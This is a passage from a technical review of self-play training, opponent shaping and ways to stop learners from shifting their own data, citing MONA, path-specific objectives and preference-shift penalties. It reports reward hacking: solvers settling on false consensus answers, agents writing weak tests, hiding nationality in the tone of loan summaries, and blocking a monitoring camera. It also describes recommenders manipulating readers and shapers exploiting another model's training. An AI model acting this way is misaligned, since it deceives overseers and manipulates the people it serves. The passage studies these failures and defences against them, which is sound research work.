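| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Consensus | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Consensus | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, whatever the rewards, every run with the gate learned, while every run without it fell below 0.01. With the gate, a solver that was never shown a correct answer did nearly as well as one that was.

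The consensus solvers failed by agreeing on wrong answers. Suppose seven of the 16 answers to a task are "0", five are correct and the other four are all different. Each "0" earns 7/16, or 0.44, and each correct answer earns 5/16, or 0.31. Training compares each answer's reward with the group's average of 0.30, so it strengthens "0" considerably and the correct answer hardly at all. Once all 16 answers are "0", they all earn the full reward, so none beats the average and training does nothing to correct the solver.

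On a clean program, careful attempts tend to agree because there is a right answer to find. When a program has no right answer, the easiest way to agree is to give the same answer regardless of the program. Pu and colleagues found that bad tasks earned more reward than good ones once the solver had settled on a false consensus. In the ungated runs, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy reached about 1.0, the largest possible, within roughly 200 steps. Pu and colleagues call this collapse because accuracy collapses, but it is also a clear case of exploiting a flawed reward, since the solver's reward was close to its maximum.

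Grounded solvers failed on Python for another reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects. This made the real output a poor guide to whether the solver understood the program. It isn't obvious why accuracy fell so far below its starting value, since a merely uninformative reward would have left it roughly unchanged.

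The twin language can't produce such programs, so its interpreter acts as a gate, and the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy. An ungated pool can still contain programs with no answer, such as ones that divide by zero. A grounded solver can't get any reward on those, but a consensus solver can, which may be why only the consensus solvers collapsed on the twin. The twin is less informative about learning because its test had 150 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. The rise from 0.53 to about 0.61 could therefore partly be chance, though the fall to 0.18 is too large to be.

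Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. Their results support this for the rewards they tried, but all their proposers were rewarded with $1-s$, which is highest for broken tasks. They didn't test giving proposers no reward for tasks the gate would reject, which might lead them to propose fewer such tasks.

They also report that, without the gate, a grounded proposer made the consensus solver collapse faster. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner, more regular programs, on which the solver could more easily reach a false consensus. The solver did collapse faster on Python, though both runs ended near zero. On the twin, the solver with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not be general.

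### Small leaks

Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit a fixed share of the tasks that failed its test, using an ungrounded proposer and a consensus solver. When the gate admitted 5% of these tasks, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output-prediction test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate admitted 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

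An engineer who watched only test accuracy would therefore have had little warning, and a broader test would have given even less. At a leak of 40%, the average over a mixture of tasks was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although the model could no longer do the task it was training on. The gap between reward and accuracy gave the earliest warning, but measuring it requires real answers for at least some training tasks.

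Bad tasks can also make up a large share of the admitted tasks even if the test wrongly passes only a small fraction of them. If 90 of every 100 proposed tasks are bad and the test passes 5% of those, it admits 4.5 bad tasks alongside the 10 good ones, so 31% of the admitted tasks are bad.

Late in training with the strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals qualified for the training pool, and learning stalled after about 440 steps. Loosening the gate didn't help in one run, where it was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450, accuracy in that run was 0.42, compared with 0.67 when the gate was strict throughout. But another run leaked 5% from the beginning and held its accuracy, so single runs may vary a lot.

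### Paying for tasks that teach something

Other researchers have tried to build validity into the proposer's reward. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer has to carry out its own task in a simulated environment, and the state it reaches becomes the solver's goal, so the goal is known to be reachable. The proposer's reward peaks when the solver succeeds 50% of the time.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, multiply the medium-difficulty reward by a validity check:

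$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{task is valid}]\cdot\big(1-2\,|s-\tfrac12|\big).$$

The first factor is 1 for a valid task and 0 otherwise. To be valid, a task that the proposer writes from one of the system's stored skills (reusable instructions for a type of task) must follow the required format, pass the skill's own validators, and have a reference answer that matches the most common answer among several attempts by the solver. Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 42.9 points on using software tools and 12.0 on logic puzzles. They write the method as a two-level problem, with the proposer and the skills in the outer level and the solver in the inner one.

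The third test is a form of consensus, so it has a similar weakness. If the proposer's reference answer is 12 and five of eight attempts also give 12, the task passes and earns 0.75 even if the right answer is 15. The skill's validators may catch the mistake, but checking whether the two roles agree won't. The risk is greatest when both roles share misconceptions.

Estimating difficulty also takes many attempts per task, which is slow when one attempt at repairing a large program takes tens of minutes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced the attempts with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the solver would succeed in one to three of eight attempts. For one small solver, training the proposer against the probe raised the share of coding tasks in this range from 10.1% to 20.0%, but the proposer drifted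 towards a single topic that the probe scored highly. Using several probes and counting only the lowest score reduced the drift and kept most of the gain.

All these rewards treat tasks of equal difficulty as equally useful, which they aren't. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates whether training on a task would help with a separate set of reference problems. Let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on the new task and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on the reference problems. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the task lowers the reference loss by approximately

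$$\eta\, g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}.$$

The proposer could raise this product by writing tasks with large gradients, so the reward uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which doesn't depend on their lengths. For example, if $g_{\text{ref}}$ is $(1,0)$, tasks with gradients $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(3,4)$ both get a reward of 0.6, although the second has a product five times as large. A task with gradient $(0,1)$ gets zero reward, no matter how well its difficulty suits the solver.

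The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on coding tasks, with 32 maths problems as the reference. The proposer never saw them.

| Training | Coding benchmarks | Maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver's reward only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty reward for the proposer | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment for the proposer | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The difficulty reward did no better on maths than leaving the proposer unrewarded. Gradient alignment beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on maths. The ranking is tentative because the maths gain is about as large as the variation between the three gradient alignment runs, and only one run left the proposer unrewarded.

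A reward based on outside problems has an advantage over one based on difficulty because the proposer can't make those problems easier. But the proposer can still exploit the reward if it sees them. In a second experiment, on Lean theorems, the proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a new one. The proof of the old theorem supplied the reference gradient. The surest way to match that gradient is to repeat the theorem, and by iteration 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut copying to below 0.5%. The solver then proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems in 150 iterations, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, and took 40% less computing time to reach 2,010. Each method had only one run.

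The most direct reward would be the solver's actual improvement. SOAR, a 2026 method by Sundaram and colleagues, trains a copy of the solver on each group of tasks and rewards the proposer for the copy's gain on reference problems. This is nearly the original two-level problem, and it takes a lot of compute. In a reimplementation for *CompassPlay*, each outer step needed 16 inner training runs, and 20 outer steps took 109 GPU-hours, compared with an average of 95 for 200 steps of gradient alignment. The reimplementation also ended with lower accuracy than the original model on both sets of benchmarks. Because it differed from SOAR in five ways, it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well SOAR works.

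### Training repeatedly on one's own outputs

A model can also supply its own training data without a reward for the proposer. One worry is that a slight tendency would then grow with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They trained a model on a few examples of a trait, collected its outputs, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those outputs, and repeated the cycle. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

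Usually the trait stayed at the same level or faded. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's level in the fourth cycle or later. In the experiments that used free-form documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 runs. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes in the data. With conversational data, belief in luck grew when the first model had 24 examples but faded almost to nothing when it had 26. When a trait did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and in one case it eventually consisted mostly of lucky emojis.

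These results make sense for plain imitation. If a model shows a trait in 30% of its outputs, about 30% of the examples it gives its successor will have the trait, and a successor that imitates well will show it in about 30% of its own outputs. Sampling error can raise or lower that share, but nothing consistently raises it.

Preference training can supply that push. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In Roe and colleagues' main version, the first cycle trained the model on examples of the trait. Later cycles used the latest model's answers as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. The traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the latest weights, but growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original weights.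 Carrying over the weights therefore matters here, as it does in PBT. The set-up assumes that people always prefer the newest model's answers, so it doesn't show how often real preferences would have this effect.

A model's useful abilities can also stop improving as it trains on its own labels. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two small maths models on answers the models had labelled themselves. After three rounds, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse, probably because wrong labels accumulated.

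### Shaping how another learner learns

When two agents learn at the same time, each can influence the data on which the other trains. Opponent shaping is the attempt to do this deliberately. The usual test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can see the previous moves. These are the rewards in the standard version, with the first player's reward given first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
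|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| First defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners, each following its own reward, usually end up defecting and get −2 each, although cooperation would give them −1 each.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave each learner a model of how the other learns. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the opponent is about to take one gradient step, and maximises the reward it expects after that step:

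$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two policies, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the players' expected rewards, and $\eta$ is the opponent's step size. The opponent's step depends on $\theta_1$, so the learner can choose a policy that leads the opponent to learn something that benefits the learner.

A smaller game shows the effect. Two players contribute amounts $x$ and $y$, and their rewards are

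$$V_1=3y-x,\qquad V_2=3x-y+2xy.$$

A naive first player ignores its effect on the second player's learning, so it contributes less because each unit it contributes lowers its payoff by 1. But the second player's slope is $2x-1$, so each extra unit of $x$ increases its next step by $2\eta$. The first player gains 3 for every unit of $y$, so its full slope is $-1+6\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 1/6, the first player does better by contributing more.

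In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners scored −1.06 on average, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs. LOLA pairs learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for naive pairs. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, the LOLA learner scored −1.28 and the naive one −1.54, both better than the average for naive pairs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, says that the researchers were surprised when tit-for-tat appeared.

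LOLA requires the opponent's policy or an estimate of it, and it looks only one learning step ahead. It also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners play each other.

### An outer loop around someone else's learning

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the assumption about how the opponent learns by turning shaping into a meta-learning problem. The inner loop contains the opponent's learning, and the outer loop learns how to steer it. Their method, M-FOS, works as follows in the prisoner's dilemma:

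1. Both players start with random policies and play an episode.
2. The opponent updates its policy with its own learning rule.
3. A neural network reads both players' previous policies and outputs M-FOS's policy for the next episode.
4. After 100 episodes, the outer loop adjusts the network to raise M-FOS's total reward over all of them, and new players begin.

The outer loop does not need the opponent's learning rule or gradients, because it observes the results of many updates. Giving up reward early is worthwhile if it makes the opponent easier to exploit later.

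| Players | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than −2, which it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated. It then alternated between defecting and a policy that made cooperation worthwhile again, and the naive learner's updates were too small to keep up with these switches. Against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and always played the best reply, M-FOS learned extortion, a strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation the other player's best response but keeps most of the gain.

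The table gives the better result from two ways of training the outer loop. With the standard algorithm PPO, M-FOS and LOLA got −1.03 and −1.02, so neither exploited the other. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with a genetic algorithm. Two M-FOS players learned to cooperate, but they began training against naive learners and gradually moved to playing each other.

Learners that try to shape each other can also both end up worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each loses 100 if neither swerves. Lu and colleagues found that a LOLA learner tends to drive straight, which makes most other learners swerve. When two LOLA learners played each other, both did this and averaged about −86, while two naive learners averaged 0.

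Later methods extend shaping to larger games and more players. Advantage Alignment, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies to investment, changes how an agent credits its actions. An action's advantage $A$ is the amount by which it turns out better than expected. Agent $i$ trains on

$$A_i^{*}(t)=A_i(t)+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_i(k)\Big)A_j(t),$$

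where $\beta$ sets the strength of shaping and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If recent steps went better than expected for agent $i$, the inner sum is positive and training favours actions that are good for the others. If they went badly, it favours actions that are bad for them. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

Not all of these findings are easy to reproduce. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports replication checks on earlier methods. LOLA's result was −1.04, very close to the original −1.06. In a larger game about collecting coins, M-FOS passed its check in two of three runs. Advantage Alignment did not reproduce its published behaviour in any of three runs, with either of two sets of payoffs. LOQA succeeded in at most one of three runs.

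### Shaping among language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted M-FOS to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters played 20 rounds per episode. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after each episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, to raise its total reward. The shaper's prompt contained a running count of past outcomes.

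In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player a reward of 1, and two naive models ended up defecting against each other. When a shaper played a naive model, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the naive model 0.10. The naive model cooperated almost every time while the shaper almost always defected, even though the naive model would have got a higher reward by defecting. Perhaps it had stopped trying defection and so got no evidence that defecting was better, like the agent that never tried the unknown option.

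Shaping helped both players when their interests were closer. In the stag hunt, hunting a stag gives a high reward only if both players do it, while hunting a hare gives a smaller but safe reward. Naive pairs settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. The shaper's designers intended its influence in both games, but in the prisoner's dilemma it benefited only one player and was an attack on the other model's training.

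These models were small, chose single-word moves and played games with two options, so the effect may differ in size for larger models that talk to each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that agents which keep training on their interactions could be vulnerable to this kind of influence from anyone they deal with.

Shaping doesn't require a dedicated outer loop either. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. It wasn't told which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work that out from the moves. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only against other learning agents, or were told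 who the opponent was, ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues traced the reason in three further experiments. An agent trained against varied fixed strategies learned to adapt within a game. When they froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, the new one learned extortion, because an opponent that adapts can be led into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, but only because both kept learning. A deployed language model that adapts within a conversation while its weights stay fixed is closer to the frozen agent.

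## Ways to stop learners from exploiting the shift

The argument that an outer loop can favour changing the data has five premises, and engineers can block it by making any one of them false. Simple options include training only on data collected in advance, which removes the learner's influence on its data, and using longer intervals or smaller populations, which weakens selection. But a recommender that never learns from new clicks goes out of date, and weaker selection also slows the search for good settings. Most proposals therefore keep both selection and learning from new data, but change which learners benefit from a shift or which effects count towards the score.

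### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which is meant to keep the effects of a learner's earlier behaviour out of its own score. The method trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment. At each step, every learner acts and collects its reward in one copy, then moves to another in a fixed rotation. The next learner in that copy inherits the effects of those actions. If $N$ is larger than the interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next outer step.

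Suppose two learners play the prisoner's dilemma from the unit tests, where each plays against the last move made in its copy. One always cooperates and the other always defects. After the first step, they get these rewards:

| | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Each stays in its own copy | 0 | −1/2 |
| They swap copies at every step | −1 | 1/2 |

The two learners' rewards add up to −1/2 with or without swapping learners between environments. Without swapping, the cooperator is half a point ahead, so population-based training (PBT) copies it. With swapping, the cooperator loses half a point by cooperating and the defector gets the benefit, which leaves the cooperator one and a half points behind.

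The same thing happens in larger groups. If one learner in a group of ten cooperates, it gets −1, the learner that follows it gets 1/2, and the other eight get −1/2. If nine cooperate and one defects, the defector gets 1/2, the learner that follows it gets −1, and the other eight get 0. Selection favours defection in both cases, which is what the designers want in this test.

With swapping, the results of both unit tests were close to those without an outer loop. The exception was a population of 10 with an interval of 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues report this without explaining it. Swapping also stopped Q-learners from settling into cooperation, because after a swap the previous move was made by another learner.

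On the simulated news site, swapping did little to reduce the shift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies diverge and the best recommendations for one set of readers may be wrong for the next.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation and found that swapping at first reduced the change in readers' interests, because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later it acted as a regulariser, keeping the recommenders from fitting one set of readers too closely. This made them more accurate, and readers' interests ended up changing more. Farquhar et al. add that rotation only weakens the incentive, since every learner eventually returns to the copies it has influenced. With 20 copies and 2,000 steps, each learner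 visits each copy 100 times. A change in a reader's tastes can last until the learner's next visit, whereas a move in the prisoner's dilemma affects only the next step.

The method also needs copies of the environment that don't affect one another. A platform could approximate them by dividing its users into groups and rotating its recommenders among the groups, but people in different groups talk to each other. The next learner assigned to a group must also be a competitor of the previous one. If a company serves everyone with the same model, that model is still exposed to the results of its own behaviour in every group.

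### Scoring on data the learner can't affect

A simpler way to make the same premise false is to compare learners on a fixed validation set, as PBT for language models does. For example, the engineers at the news site from earlier, whose recommender was right 75% of the time, could have saved a representative sample of clicks before anything changed and compared learners on that sample.

| What happened | Accuracy on current readers | Accuracy on the saved clicks |
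|---|---|---|
| The model improved | 80% | 80% |
| Half of the varied readers left | 80% | 75% |
| The varied readers' tastes narrowed | 80% | 75% |

Current accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the saved clicks can be used to distinguish the better model from the two kinds of shift. If the outer loop selects recommenders using those clicks, a recommender gains no advantage from having driven readers away.

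The outer loop isn't penalized for a shift either. The inner loop still trains on whatever readers remain, and the score does not account for those who left. The saved clicks also become less relevant over time. Suppose an election changes readers' interests. One recommender is right on 80% of the saved clicks but only 65% of today's, while another is right on 75% of both. The outer loop will pick the first, although the second serves the present readers better.

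Refreshing the sample with clicks from each recommender's own readers would keep it current, but would again reward the recommender for changing those readers. Engineers could instead collect new clicks from readers whom none of the competing recommenders has served. This works better for predictions than for conversations, because a log of past chats doesn't show how a user would have answered a different reply.

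### Leaving some effects out of the score

Path-specific objectives apply the same idea to selected parts of the environment. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example. The learner gets credit for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part.

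Let $a$ be an action, $Z_a$ the way the delicate part would develop after that action, and $U$ the total reward. An ordinary agent and a path-specific one then maximise different quantities:

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_a)\big], \qquad \text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big].$$

Here $\bar a$ is a default action, so $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed without the agent's choice. The designers have to estimate this. They can assume the delicate part stays the same (a fixed state), write down a rule for how it usually changes (a state baseline), or simulate it under a policy they trust (a policy baseline). The estimate must not depend on what the agent does, or the incentive returns.

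In the first test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on that path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. With a fixed state, the program scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

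The designers could also have penalised pushing, which would have been enough in a world with three actions. But they can't list every harmful way to influence someone's beliefs, and the path-specific objective doesn't require them to.

The second test used Krueger and colleagues' news site. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as an ordinary part of the environment, because they thought a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that PBT used. In the fixed-state version, PBT compared recommenders as if readers still had their original interests. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline reduced the change in interests by the end of training, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

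Interests still changed considerably. In this simulation, even a recommender that picks articles at random changes them, and an accurate one changes them faster because it keeps showing the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that behaviour which isn't aimed at changing it seldom does harm. A single example can disprove stability, but proving it is hard. If the articles a reader finds most interesting also radicalise that reader, a recommender can cause this harm without any incentive to do so.

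The method also requires designers to have a causal model of the environment, a way to observe the delicate part, and a decision about what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical question. Estimating effects that unfold over several steps requires a simulator or further assumptions, because experiments alone aren't enough.

### Penalising changes in preferences

Another approach is to penalise the learner for changing people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) name a few changes that they consider fairly safe and penalise the recommender for moving users away from those. This way, they don't have to define which changes are bad.

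Let $\hat r_t(u)$ be the value of the item a user picks at step $t$, judged by preferences $u$. If the user's actual preferences are $u_t$ and the safe ones are $u^{\text{safe}}_t$, the distance between them is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t)-\hat r_t(u^{\text{safe}}_t)\big].$$

The distance is large when users now enjoy items that they wouldn't have enjoyed under the safe preferences. Carroll and colleagues use two safe versions: the user's initial preferences $u_0$, and the "natural" preferences $u^{\text{nat}}_t$ that the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. Subtracting a third of each distance from the user's engagement, and multiplying by three, gives the objective they used in training:

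$$\hat r_t(u_t)+\hat r_t(u_0)+\hat r_t(u^{\text{nat}}_t).$$

Nobody can observe the last term, so a neural network has to predict it. Carroll and colleagues trained one on logs of what earlier recommenders showed users and what the users chose. The network infers a user's preferences from these choices and can simulate how those preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

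They tested the method on simulated users who drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The table gives totals for recommenders that were trained directly on these users and evaluated with full knowledge of the users' preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
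| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by leading users to tastes they would originally have disliked. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%, which a company would notice. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to increase exactly that sum.

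A real company would have to train and evaluate its recommender with a learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues did so, the penalised recommender still did much better, but the model overestimated the unpenalised one, giving a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The simulated users also had a built-in tendency that long-horizon training could exploit, which real users may not have.

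### No incentive to change, or an incentive to preserve

Carroll and colleagues warn that a recommender that minimised only the distance from users' initial preferences would act to keep those preferences the same, rather than being indifferent to whether they changed.

Suppose a reader values sports articles at 0.8 and chess articles at 0.2. The reader then takes up chess with a friend, without any influence from the recommender, and the values change to 0.3 for sports and 0.7 for chess.

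| What counts | Sport | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Present and initial preferences | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Present, initial and natural preferences | 1.4 | 1.6 |

A recommender scored on present and initial preferences gets a higher score by showing sport, so it works against a change that the reader made freely. The third score avoids this because the reader would have taken up chess anyway, so the natural preferences also favour chess. A path-specific recommender that starts from the reader's present interests also shows chess, and it gains nothing from causing or reversing such a change.

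An indifferent agent can also behave in ways that look bad. In the ice cream test, Farquhar and colleagues also made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. If it accidentally pushes the person into the river, it takes the short way because the path is clear. The objective gives it no reason to push anyone in or pull anyone out. Designers who want a system to repair harm have to reward that separately and define what counts as harm.

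### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The remedies above mostly deal with an outer loop, but an ordinary reinforcement learner with a long horizon can learn to shift the data without one. Setting its discount factor to zero removes the credit for later rewards, but also keeps it from learning useful plans.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep some of the planning. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step $i$, ordinary training and MONA favour actions that raise different totals:

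$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j, \qquad \text{MONA: } r_i+r^A_i.$$

The approval $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a model or a research team, but has to judge the action before seeing its results. The agent can still learn a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gets no credit for a plan that succeeds in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

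To train a news recommender, an editor could rate each suggested article for its lasting value to the reader. If the article also makes the reader easier to predict next month, the resulting extra clicks don't affect the training signal for that suggestion.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same rewards:

| Task | What ordinary training learned | What MONA learned |
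|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so simple that poor code passes | Better tests, and code that did better on held-out tests |
| Summarise a loan application without nationality, then decide from the summary | To hide the nationality in the summary's tone | To decide without it |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

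The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a small grid world. In the loan task, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent avoided the penalty by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, the ordinary agent's results became much worse, while MONA's stayed the same.

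MONA no longer gave this protection once the approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the program approved a summary by passing it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and checking whether the copy decided correctly. The agent went back to hiding the nationality in the tone. It could no longer coordinate with its later step, but it could still influence the frozen copy.

The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The agent still has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. It also can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, which is why Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025.

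A good overseer is also hard to build. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera task. In the original data, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval cheated in none and did the task properly in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a score from two simple classifiers, the estimated chance of intended behaviour minus the estimated chance of cheating. The best run never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

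That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's runs were also very short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training could bring back the skill, the cheating or both. Heath lists recommenders among the systems worth testing next, and thinks the main difficulty there is getting an approval signal that reflects real value to the user instead of engagement.

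### Hiding an incentive or removing it

Krueger and colleagues consider it useful to hide an incentive, for example by making a learner myopic. This discourages a whole class of strategies, such as those that rely on manipulating people, before anyone has identified those strategies. But in the unit tests, adding PBT was enough to reveal the incentive.

The same could happen to MONA if engineers trained eight agents with it and then let PBT copy the ones that earned the most reward in practice. The inner loop would still be short-sighted, but the outer loop would select on outcomes that no overseer approved. To keep the protection, the outer loop would have to use the approval too. Whether an incentive stays hidden therefore depends on every process that later selects among the learners, including any added years later.

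Removing the incentive would avoid this, because no selection process that used the score could then find it. The obvious way to remove it is to correct the score. On the news site, losing 25 readers raised accuracy by 5 points, so a bonus of 0.2 points for each reader kept would exactly cancel the gain. A smaller bonus would still reward the recommender for driving readers away, and a larger one would reward it for keeping them by any means, including sensational headlines. If losing 25 readers raises accuracy by 6 points next month, the right bonus becomes 0.24. Path-specific objectives avoid the need to match a bonus to the gain, but someone must first decide which influence shouldn't count.

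Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that both sides of this dispute understate the problem. They object to relying on myopia because a shorter horizon removes some harmful incentives but creates others. In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under Bob's original preferences the first step is worth −100, and under his new ones each later step is worth +100, so the total is positive only over three steps or more. A myopic system would therefore not manipulate him. But clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses users' trust later, so a myopic system favours it and a longer horizon discourages it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

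Removing the incentive requires a choice about whose judgement counts when a person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be useful. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when training starts, scoring by initial preferences favours keeping him that way, and drawing him back if he changes his mind. Scoring this way can even push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition makes him one, and he then hates the life.

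Scoring a system by a person's natural preferences lets the person change, but gives the system no credit for helping them change for the better, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Under this scoring, the system would also still make the man a poet. A stricter rule forbids the system to alter how preferences develop at all, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system can satisfy it only by doing nothing. Their own proposal allows influence if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This permits some help, but Bob's two sets of preferences disagree so completely that in his case the system must still do nothing.
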